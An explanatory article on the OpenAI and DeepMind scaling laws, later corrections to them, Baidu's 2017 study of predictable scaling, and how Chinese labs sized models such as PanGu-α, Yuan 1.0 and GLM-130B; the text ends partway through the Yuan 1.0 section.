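# How Chinese AI labs used the OpenAI and DeepMind scaling laws to plan models and compute

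## What the OpenAI and DeepMind papers told a planner

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts a language model's loss from its size, the amount of text it trains on, or the computation used to train it. A language model learns by guessing the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the average error of those guesses, so lower is better. Power-law fits of this kind go back at least to Baidu's 2017 study of predictable scaling, but two later papers made them a routine way of planning large models. OpenAI published the first in January 2020, and DeepMind, a sister company of Google, published the second in March 2022, contradicting OpenAI on how best to use a given amount of computation for training. DeepSeek, Tencent, StepFun and other Chinese developers worked from both papers, citing the equations, re-estimating the constants on their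 own data, and sometimes replacing the equations.

A lab needs such an equation because, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) explains, it can typically train a large model only once. It usually knows in advance how many chips it will have and for how long, which fixes the amount of computation. It can train a few hundred small models first, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to that amount. In the DeepMind team's experiments at fixed budgets, the largest budget was about 190 times smaller than the one they were planning for.

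A planner could use the two papers to predict the loss, choose the batch size and learning rate, and decide how to split the budget between a bigger model and more text. The advice on any one of these can be wrong even if the rest is right.

### Forecasting the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Write $N$ for the number of parameters, $D$ for the number of training tokens and $C$ for the training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. When only one of the three holds the model back, they found, the loss follows a power law in it:

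$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. Ten times the compute, if allocated well, cuts the loss by about 11%. These gains are small, but forecasting is possible because they stayed regular over more than six orders of magnitude.

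Compute follows from the other two quantities. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network, and the backward pass that works out the corrections costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Hoffmann and colleagues later compared this shortcut with a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two differed by at most about 10%.

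OpenAI's forecasts came with two warnings. The first was that the constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, so a lab with a different tokenizer could not simply copy them, especially if it trained largely on Chinese text. The second was that the equations could not hold indefinitely, because they let the predicted loss fall toward zero, while real text is never perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws start to contradict each other at around $10^4$ petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten. They considered this point many orders of magnitude away. It equals about $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and within two years DeepMind had trained Gopher with about two thirds of that.

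### Batch size and learning rate

Text reaches a model in batches, and after each batch the optimizer (the algorithm that does the learning) adjusts the parameters once. That is one step. Larger batches give a less noisy idea of which way to adjust, so the run needs fewer steps, and many chips can share the work of each step. Past some point the extra text in a batch adds almost nothing. That point is the critical batch size, and OpenAI researchers had worked out the theory of it before the scaling-law paper, in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). To reach a given loss, the number of steps $S$ and the amount of data $E$ trade off as

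$$\frac{S_{\min}}{S} + \frac{E_{\min}}{E} = 1, \qquad B_{\mathrm{crit}} = \frac{E_{\min}}{S_{\min}}$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the fewest steps that could do it and $E_{\min}$ the least data. A lab that trains exactly at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum of each. Smaller batches save compute and cost time, and larger ones do the reverse.

Kaplan and colleagues measured the critical batch size for language models and found that it depends on the loss and hardly at all on the size of the model: $B_{\mathrm{crit}} \approx 2 \times 10^8 / L^{4.8}$ tokens. It is about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3, and it doubles each time the loss falls by 13%. A planner could therefore put most of the extra data in a bigger run into bigger batches, with almost no increase in the number of steps.

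On the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, the advice was much thinner. OpenAI's paper gives a rule of thumb,

$$LR(N) \approx 0.003239 - 0.0001395 \,\ln N$$

and adds that it breaks down above 10 billion parameters. Indeed it reaches zero at about 12 billion. The DeepMind team did not try to do better. They took batch size and peak learning rate from existing practice and added one firm instruction of their own, about the schedule. The learning rate normally falls over the course of a run, and the fall should last about as long as the run does. When they planned for a run more than 25% longer than the real one, the final loss was clearly worse. So a lab with a 100-billion-parameter model in mind had no formula for its peak learning rate from either paper.

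### Dividing the budget

For a fixed $C$, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues combined their equation for learning curves with the critical batch size, looked for the lowest loss at each budget, and arrived at

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

OpenAI's 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Its reasoning was that large models learn more from each token, so it is more efficient to train a very large one and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above the level where it would settle. Labs more or less did this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model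 had 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues asked the same question with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and answered it in three ways. In the simplest, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute $C$. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$.

DeepMind's IsoFLOP method became the most popular of its three. The team fixed a compute budget and trained models of different sizes, each on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because small models lack capacity and large ones have seen too little text. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to the results gives the compute-optimal size for that budget. The team repeated this for nine budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, then plotted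 the optimal sizes against compute on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line with a slope of 0.49. The same procedure gave slopes of 0.50 on a web text dataset and 0.53 on a dataset of computer code.

The remaining method fits one equation to all the runs together:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the floor that OpenAI's laws lacked, the loss of a perfect predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third the penalty for having finite training. The best split follows with a little calculus. Replace $D$ by $C/(6N)$, so that $N$ is the only unknown, and set the derivative of the loss to zero. The result is

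$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the optimum, then, one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

$$N_{\mathrm{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

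If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, both exponents are about one half. As the compute budget increases, model size and training data then grow at about the same rate, so the number of tokens per parameter stays roughly constant.

The DeepMind team tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the budget they had spent on Gopher. By their count that was $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The budget makes a good worked example, but it needs better coefficients than the ones in the paper. The team's fit of the loss equation was faulty. It put the optimum for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the other two methods. (Anyone who uses the rounded exponents printed in the text gets 32 billion.) DeepMind never released the raw IsoFLOP runs, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, so Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues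 (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, which one of the original authors confirmed. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Their refit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself:

$$E = 1.8172, \qquad A = 482.01, \qquad \alpha = 0.3478, \qquad B = 2085.43, \qquad \beta = 0.3658$$

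With these numbers, $G$ is about 0.12 and the exponent for model size is 0.513. Setting $C = 5.76 \times 10^{23}$ gives 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens. OpenAI's formula, $N = 1.3 \times 10^9 \times C^{0.73}$ with $C$ in petaflop-days, gives a very different result. Its $C$ is the minimum compute, so a planner first halves the budget to allow for training at the critical batch size.

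| Plan for Gopher's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss by the refitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2020 rule | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.4 | 2.013 |
| Gopher, as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.974 |
| Optimum of the refitted equation | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 1.974 |

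The small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. By the same equation, a well-divided budget of $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP (47 billion parameters and 0.88 trillion tokens) would have matched Gopher's loss. DeepMind used about twice that much to train Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. In a smaller trial at $10^{21}$ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model with 2.8 billion parameters, following their own method, and one with 4.7 billion, following OpenAI's rule. The smaller model ended with the lower loss.

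The predicted loss also changes very little near the optimal model size. If the lab halves the optimal size and doubles the training data, the predicted loss rises only from 1.974 to 1.979. This is why so many developers now over-train, or train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal. They give up little performance for the same training compute, and the smaller model needs less compute each time it is used.

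Still, the evidence at full scale for how to split compute between parameters and data came from only two models, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. They also saw the line of optimal model sizes bend slightly downwards at high compute, which would mean that even Chinchilla's recipe calls for slightly too many parameters.

### Why the two papers disagreed

The learning-rate schedule turns out to explain rather little of the difference between the two papers' results, although Hoffmann and colleagues thought it was the cause and many people repeated their plausible explanation. They argued that OpenAI's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model judged partway through still had a high learning rate and looked worse than it would have after a short run with a schedule to match.

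In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated OpenAI's experiment with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, then removed its peculiarities one at a time. They made over 900 training runs on two datasets. The exponent $a$ in $N \propto C^a$, where $N$ is the optimal model size and $C$ is compute, is the main result to compare as each peculiarity is removed.

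| Setup, with each correction added to the last | $a$ on OpenWebText2 | $a$ on RefinedWeb | Optimal tokens per parameter across budgets (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's setup | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output-layer compute included | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each size (no decay) | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

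The biggest single drop in the slope comes from counting the output layer, which OpenAI's team left out of its parameter and compute totals. That layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each of some 50,000 possible tokens. It accounts for a small share of the computation in a big model, but 94% of the parameters in the linear layers of Porian and colleagues' smallest model. Leaving it out therefore understates the size of small models much more than large ones, which makes the fitted line too steep.

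Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. That can be longer than a small model's entire optimal training run. Small models therefore had to train on extra text to finish the warmup, which made them seem to need more data than they do. Once budgets were large enough for the warmup not to matter, the optimal amount of text barely grew, and nearly all further compute seemed best used for larger models.

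Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as DeepMind's explanation implies one should, changes the exponent by only 0.03. In the last row, Porian and colleagues dropped the decay and held the learning rate constant after warmup. They still got an exponent of one half once they had tuned the learning rate, batch size and one optimizer setting for each model size, an approach they took from DeepSeek's scaling-law study. With OpenAI's fixed batch of about half a million tokens, the smallest models had trained for only a few hundred steps.

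The table starts at 0.84 to 0.86, while OpenAI's published exponent is 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues had measured 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 by calculation to account for batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but went back to the long warmup and left the output layer out of the compute count, they got 0.717. Those two errors therefore account for most of the difference between OpenAI's published 0.73 and DeepMind's 0.50.

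These experiments were small, with the largest model under a billion parameters, and the authors point out that all of the problems fade with scale. Still, the corrected line, extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, lands within 15% of Chinchilla's size, which is a strong result for such a long extrapolation. This is a problem for a lab with little compute to spare for experiments, because the smaller its test runs, the more its answer can depend on how it counts parameters and which training settings it uses.

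### Later checks, and the laws in 2026

The parameter counts behind Chinchilla were also in doubt. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recomputed the counts for DeepMind's 50 models from the architectures listed in DeepMind's paper. With a standard formula, none of the 50 matched the published count, and the worst was off by 15.2%. They refitted the loss equation with three versions of the counts, and the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. They also distorted the counts deliberately and found that multiplying them all by the same factor changes the ratio but leaves it constant across compute budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model is more harmful because it makes the ratio drift as compute grows. Omitting the output layer causes roughly this kind of error, so their result fits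 well with Porian and colleagues' findings.

Later evidence supports the equal split. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that optimal model size grows as the square root of compute both in DeepMind's data and in a larger, more recent set of runs. The coefficients are less reliable, as is the usual method of estimating them. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the IsoFLOP method, which labs from Meta to DeepSeek have used, is biased even on perfect data. The method fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve, but the true curve is lopsided whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, so the parabola's minimum is in the wrong place. On noise-free data generated from DeepMind's published equation, the error is about 4% with a wide range of model sizes. On the data Meta published for its Llama 3 models, where the sampled sizes were also off-centre, the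 method recommends about 60% too many tokens. Because loss changes little near the minimum, Czech and colleagues estimate that this error costs only 6.5% of the training budget, or 1.4 million dollars.

The loss equation adds a penalty for model size to a penalty for data, treating their effects as independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that this misjudges the loss when a model has very little or very much text for its size. They corrected it by raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which brings back a feature of OpenAI's 2020 equation. On their own grid of runs at Meta, the average error for models well beyond the fitted range fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second grid, from other researchers, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A bigger concern for a planner is that the original and revised equations,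 fitted to the same runs, give optimal ratios of tokens to parameters that differ more than tenfold at the budgets of today's largest models.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) supports OpenAI's finding that the critical batch size hardly depends on model size, but finds that it depends on the number of training tokens. Porian and colleagues doubt the idea of a critical batch size, at least for small models, because batches in their runs could also be too small, which the theory does not allow for.

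By late 2026, the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter has a narrower use than it had in 2022. It minimises training loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Czech and colleagues report that developers still often train the largest model of a family near the compute-optimal point, but deliberately over-train the smaller ones. Forecasting has held up better. According to Videau and colleagues, leading labs predict the loss of their biggest runs almost entirely from simple power laws in compute, with the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed. But loss now reflects less of a model's quality than it did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that more compute in initial training continues to improve models, but that a growing share of the gains comes from techniques that developers apply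 afterwards, which neither the OpenAI nor the DeepMind paper covers.

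## Baidu's 2017 study of predictable scaling

In December 2017, about two years before OpenAI's paper, nine researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu reported that a neural network's error falls along a predictable curve as its training set grows. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured such curves in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The experiments took roughly 50 years of combined computing time on GPUs, the chips that train most neural networks. The team wanted to know in advance how much data and computation an improvement would require. The usual alternative, looking for a better network design, often depended on what they called "unreliable epiphany".

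### What theory and earlier measurements suggested

A learning curve plots the error on unseen examples against the number of training examples, $m$. Theorists had long expected a power law:

$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha\, m^{\beta_g}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the problem, and the exponent $\beta_g$ sets how steeply the error falls. Most theoretical work predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues work through a coin-toss example of −0.5 in an appendix. If a model estimates a fair coin's chance of heads by counting heads in $m$ tosses, its average error is about $1/\sqrt{2\pi m}$, so it needs four times as many tosses to halve the error.

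Few people had measured how real systems improve with more data. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between commonly confused words, using larger and larger parts of a billion-word corpus, and the Baidu team read their results as a power law. Baidu's own speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, had also followed a power law. With the model fixed at 68 million parameters, its word error rate fell as a power of the amount of training speech. But Sun and colleagues concluded in 2017 that image classification improves only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so it was still unclear whether power laws held across deep learning.

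### How the team measured a learning curve

For each task, the researchers chose network designs with the best published results, shuffled a large training set and cut it into shards. Each shard was about twice the size of the one before (0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), and the sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude. The researchers scored every model on a validation set that overlapped with none of the shards.

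A shard with 0.1% of the data needs a much smaller model than the full dataset does, so the team had to find the best model size for each shard. They first removed weight decay and similar regularization that limits a model's capacity. They then tried many combinations of depth and width on the smallest shard and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. They used that result to guess the best size for the next shard, trained a range of models around the guess, and in most cases varied the batch size and learning rate too. Repeating this up to the largest shard gave them one curve for the lowest error at each amount of data and another for the model size that achieved it.

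The translation experiment shows why it matters to search for the best model at each data size. The team first trained models with a fixed 17 million and 48 million parameters on German–English sentence pairs. As the data grew, the error followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of −0.360 and −0.300 respectively. The constant is the error that remains once the model has run out of capacity. But a developer with more text would normally train a bigger model. When the team took the best model at each data size, the power law held over a wider range of data and was much shallower, with a projected exponent of −0.128. A forecast from a single fixed model would therefore have predicted too much improvement at first, and then a plateau that a larger model avoids.

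### The exponents

Errors fell much more slowly than theory predicted, and the rate differed widely between tasks. The last column of the table is $2^{1/|\beta_g|}$, where $\beta_g$ is the exponent, and assumes that the power law continues that far.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, words | Loss | −0.0656 | 39,000 times as much |
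| Language modelling, characters | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Image classification | Wrong labels | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Image classification | Loss | −0.350 | 7 times |
| Classical theory | – | −0.5 | 4 times |

Hestness and colleagues could not explain these values and invited theorists to do so. The exponent also depends on the error measure. When the team counted an image label as correct if it was among the network's five best guesses, the same classifiers had an exponent of −0.488, close to the classical value and outside the paper's typical range of −0.07 to −0.35. Comparing exponents across tasks is therefore risky, though it is somewhat safer to compare two designs on the same task with the same error measure.

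The most surprising result from those comparisons was that better designs lowered the whole curve but barely changed its slope. For word-level language models, the team compared LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads text in order and carries a memory along, with recurrent highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure, and found nearly identical slopes. LSTMs with four layers were about 1.5% less accurate than LSTMs with two, but gained proportionally as much from extra text. In speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 and a newer design had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

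Lowering the loss curve without changing its slope has the same effect as multiplying the training data by a constant. On character-level models, the Adam optimizer cut the loss by about 5% compared with plain gradient descent. At an exponent of −0.094, that equals about 1.7 times as much text at any dataset size. A lab can therefore compare designs on small datasets and expect the better one to stay ahead on larger ones. Hestness and colleagues recommend this, but warn that below some amount of data (about 25 pictures per category for their image classifiers) a network does no better than guessing, so comparisons there are useless. The evidence for a constant slope comes from a handful of pairs of designs, none of them Transformers, and the researchers say only that they had not yet found anything that changes the slope.

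### Language models and their size

The team found their most robust curves in language modelling. They trained the word-level models on between 0.1% and 40% of the Billion Word dataset, an English corpus, with a vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on several hundred times more text than the largest of these subsets.

The first curves were not straight. Word models began to miss the trend at 10% of the corpus and character models at 2%. The researchers attributed this to bad settings rather than a limit of the law, and larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap. Tuning the points that miss a line until they reach it is somewhat circular, but tuning can only find a loss that the model was able to reach, and the tuned word models stopped at the line or just above it. Labs that later fitted their own laws faced the same difficulty, because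 a bad learning rate on the larger runs looks just like diminishing returns.

The best model size also followed a power law in the amount of data, with a positive exponent $\beta_p$:

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto D^{\beta_p}$$

The exponent $\beta_p$, which relates the best model size to training set size, was below one wherever the team could estimate it, so the best model grew more slowly than its training set. For word-level language models, it was 0.69 (±5%) with two-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, and 0.78 with four-layer LSTMs. For character-level models, it was 0.78 with gradient descent and 0.92 with Adam, though the models trained with Adam needed roughly 8 to 11 times as many parameters. For image classifiers, it was 0.573. The team tested too few model sizes in speech recognition to estimate the exponent.

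### What a planner could take from it

Suppose a developer has a two-layer LSTM that predicts words, and can get ten times as much text. According to Baidu's fits, the loss will fall by 14% and the best model will have 4.9 times as many parameters. If the number of passes over the text stays the same, computation grows in proportion to both the text and the parameters, so it rises about 49-fold. The developer can then decide whether a 14% lower loss is worth that much more computation. Hestness and colleagues proposed that companies use the curves in this way to set accuracy targets, decide whether to collect more data, and work out what machines they would need.

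Baidu's researchers also saw a use for predictable scaling in chip design. Low-precision arithmetic makes calculations faster but less exact, which can reduce a model's accuracy by up to 20%. A developer might recover the loss by using the extra speed to train on more data, and the exponents show where this would be worthwhile. Undoing a 20% rise in error takes about 1.8 times as much data in speech recognition, but about 16 times as much in word-level language modelling.

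The Baidu team looked for the model size that performed best on a given amount of data, however much compute the training took. Overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, keeps the best model from being larger. A lab with plenty of fresh text is limited by its chips instead, and the team ran no experiments at equal compute to show how such a lab should divide its budget between model size and data.

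With 49 times the compute, OpenAI's 2020 rule gives a model 17 times larger and 2.9 times as much text, while DeepMind's gives 7 times of each. Converting Baidu's fits for word models gives 4.9 times the parameters and 10 times the text. This is a smaller model and more text than DeepMind's rule gives, but it is closer to DeepMind's result than OpenAI's is. The closeness is mostly luck, because overfitting and compute are different constraints and need not lead to the same model size.

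The study had other gaps. Its language models were all recurrent networks. Hestness and colleagues did not test the Transformer, which Google researchers had introduced only that June. They had no single equation for loss in terms of both parameters and data, so a planner could not calculate the penalty for choosing a model smaller than the best one, as developers do when they over-train. They offered observations on batch size and learning rate but no formula. They expected every curve to flatten at an irreducible error, but they never reached it on a real task and could not say where it was. Although Baidu is a Chinese company, the language models and speech recognisers were trained on English and the translation was from German to English, so a developer working in Chinese would have had to measure the curves again.

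### Who was first?

Dario Amodei drew new attention to Baidu's part in this history on a podcast in November 2024. He co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper and now runs the AI company Anthropic, but had no part in the 2017 study. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls joining Andrew Ng's group at Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition. As a newcomer, he wondered what would happen if the team trained bigger networks on more data, and he noticed that the networks kept improving. "I didn't measure things precisely in those days," he adds, and at first he thought the pattern might be limited to speech.

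By early January 2025, the question of who came first was in the news. *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a news report reposted by Sensi Tech Hub, cites Amodei's remarks and describes a revived debate over whether Baidu had worked out the theoretical basis of large models before OpenAI. Others had already credited Baidu, though for the 2017 paper. In TIME that November, Booth (2024) attributed the finding to Baidu's researchers and the term "scaling laws" to OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI also says that the modern study of scaling laws "arguably started" with Hestness and colleagues.

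Accounts of the dispute tend to confuse Amodei's impression from 2014 with the measurements of 2017. A Chinese profile published after Anthropic's stock market debut, 虎嗅网's *百度最狠前员工* (2026) ("Baidu's Most Ruthless Former Employee"), traces scaling laws to Deep Speech 2 and leaves out the 2017 study. It describes accuracy climbing along a smooth curve as model, data and computation grew together. Hestness and colleagues credit the Deep Speech 2 paper only with a power law in data at one model size. Gregory Diamos worked on both projects and, according to the profile, recommended hiring Amodei. But Amodei left Baidu at the end of 2015, two years before the study came out.

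Baidu arguably made the first broad measurement of power laws in deep learning, including language models. In the podcast, Amodei describes the 2020 paper as the one "where we first showed it for language". If he meant the first by anyone, he was wrong about data, whose effect Baidu's word and character curves had already shown, though his claim is fairer for compute. Booth's summary, that Baidu showed predictable gains from more data and computing power, overstates Baidu's result, since the team varied the data and computation changed as a result. OpenAI's paper added Transformers, separate laws for model size and compute, and a rule for allocating a compute budget.

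Even for Amodei, the experience at Baidu was not decisive. He says in the podcast that language "clicked" for him when he saw the results of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. In an interview with the investment firm a16z, he dates his confidence in scaling to GPT-2, in 2019.

### Baidu after the study

The nine authors listed only Baidu Research as their affiliation, and they published during an upheaval in Baidu's AI work. The journalist 成 (2026), in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* ("What Did Anthropic's Founder Go Through at Baidu?"), describes a long rivalry between Ng's Silicon Valley laboratory, where Amodei and Diamos had worked, and the search division's engineers in Beijing. The laboratory had more advanced methods but little access to data from real users, and its Deep Speech system never replaced the existing one across Baidu's products. Ng left in March 2017. Within months, Baidu had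 merged the laboratory into its self-driving unit and other departments, and Wang Haifeng, from the search side, had taken over Ng's teams.

Baidu went on to build the ERNIE family of language models and released the chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023, as Fortune (2025) reports. Neither Chinese account mentions ERNIE or the 2017 study, so they provide no evidence that the company used the study's curves to choose the size of an ERNIE model or its amount of training text. The break-up of the laboratory is one plausible reason the work might have had little influence inside Baidu, but only records of how the ERNIE teams planned their models could confirm that.

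## Chinese large models of 2021 and 2022

The first Chinese developers to train models on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3 described their choices in some detail, so understanding them requires less guesswork than understanding Baidu's choices for ERNIE. In April 2021, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) presented a 207-billion-parameter model built by Huawei and its partners. That October, *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presented a 246-billion-parameter model from the server maker Inspur. In mid-2022, Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu AI trained a 130-billion-parameter model, described in *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022). A much smaller model from Tencent's WeChat is also relevant because *WeLM* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives Chinchilla as a reason for the model's size.

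### What a follower of OpenAI's rule would have built

Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, most of any new compute goes into model size, which leads to the strategy that *EfficientLLM* (2025) describes as "extremely large N with limited data". A Chinese team might have built such a model because it used OpenAI's equations, but it might equally have copied GPT-3 or wanted the largest model in China, and the parameter count alone doesn't show which.

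A team plans by a scaling law when it puts its own numbers into the equation and acts on the answer, as Baichuan did in 2023 when it forecast the loss of Baichuan 2. Citing the law can mean much less than that. The last two columns of the table show the model size that each rule would have given for the same training compute, taken as $6ND$. (OpenAI's formula again uses half of the budget.)

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size by OpenAI's rule | Size at 20 tokens per parameter |
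|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 312 billion | 51 billion |
| PanGu-α, from its training schedule | 207 billion | 409 billion | 2.0 | 442 billion | 65 billion |
| PanGu-α, from Inspur's compute figure | 207 billion | 43 billion | 0.2 | 83 billion | 21 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 0.7 | 275 billion | 47 billion |
| WeLM | 10 billion | 300 billion | 30 | 39 billion | 12 billion |
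| GLM-130B | 130 billion | 400 billion | 3.1 | 310 billion | 51 billion |

All three of the large Chinese models were trained on far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. GLM-130B fell short by a factor of six and Yuan 1.0 by a factor of 27. OpenAI's rule would have made GPT-3 nearly twice as large, so a team that copied GPT-3 was not following that rule even indirectly.

### PanGu-α

Huawei's team (Zeng and colleagues) wanted a Chinese counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained mainly on English and offered only through a restricted service. They propose a model of "up to 200 billion" parameters, note that it would be the largest in Chinese, and give no other reason for the number. They cite the GPT-3 paper throughout but never OpenAI's scaling-law paper. They use the term "scaling law" once, without a citation, when they suggest in the conclusion that models combining text with images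 and speech may also improve with size and data.

The team also used comparison to decide how much text it needed. It judged the existing Chinese datasets too small for a 200-billion-parameter model after comparing them with those used to train English models, such as GPT-3's 570 gigabytes, and then built a 1.1-terabyte dataset.

It is hard to establish how many tokens PanGu-α was trained on, because Huawei's team never states a total. The training schedule lists 260,000 steps, half with batches of 2,048 sequences and half with 1,024, each sequence 1,024 tokens long, which makes 409 billion tokens. A table of how often the team sampled each source adds up to about 318 billion, but the table is inconsistent, because public datasets make up 10% of the mix in one column and about 30% in another. Inspur's team later put PanGu-α's training at 796 petaflop-days, which by their own formula means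 only 43 billion tokens. Huawei may have planned 260,000 steps and stopped the run early, but this is a guess.

PanGu-α's size does not appear to come from OpenAI's scaling rule, whichever figure for its training data is correct. If the model was trained on 409 billion tokens, it is less than half as large as the rule would have made it. If it was trained on 43 billion, it is two and a half times too large even by that rule.

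Zeng and colleagues at Huawei called their models "still under-trained" because the loss was still falling when training ended. They wrote this eleven months before DeepMind published Chinchilla, and they meant that the loss curve had not flattened. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "under-trained" in the sense it took on after Chinchilla, for a model too large for its token budget. Huawei's team treated the unfinished curve as a shortfall, although OpenAI's rule recommends stopping training before the loss levels off.

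The team also trained versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, which gave it some of the data for a scaling study, but it reported the three results without fitting a curve to them. From the smallest model to the largest, parameters rose 80-fold and the loss on held-out web text fell by 7%. OpenAI's law for model size predicts a fall of 28% when nothing else limits the model. The comparison is rough because the three models trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, but it suggests that the largest model needed more training rather than more parameters.

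### Yuan 1.0

Wu and colleagues at Inspur cite OpenAI's 2020 paper twice. They open with its general finding that Transformers keep improving as model size, data and compute grow. Later they cite it, along with another paper, for the warning that very large batches make training numerically unstable, and they keep their batches below 10 million tokens. They do not use OpenAI's formula for the critical batch size.

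They had plenty of formulas of their own, all about speed. A model this large has to be spread over many chips, 2,128 of them in this case, and the chips lose time waiting for one another. In pipeline parallelism, for example, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results on to the next group. With $p$ groups and $m$ small batches moving through the line, the idle time as a fraction of the useful time is

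$$f = \frac{p-1}{m}$$

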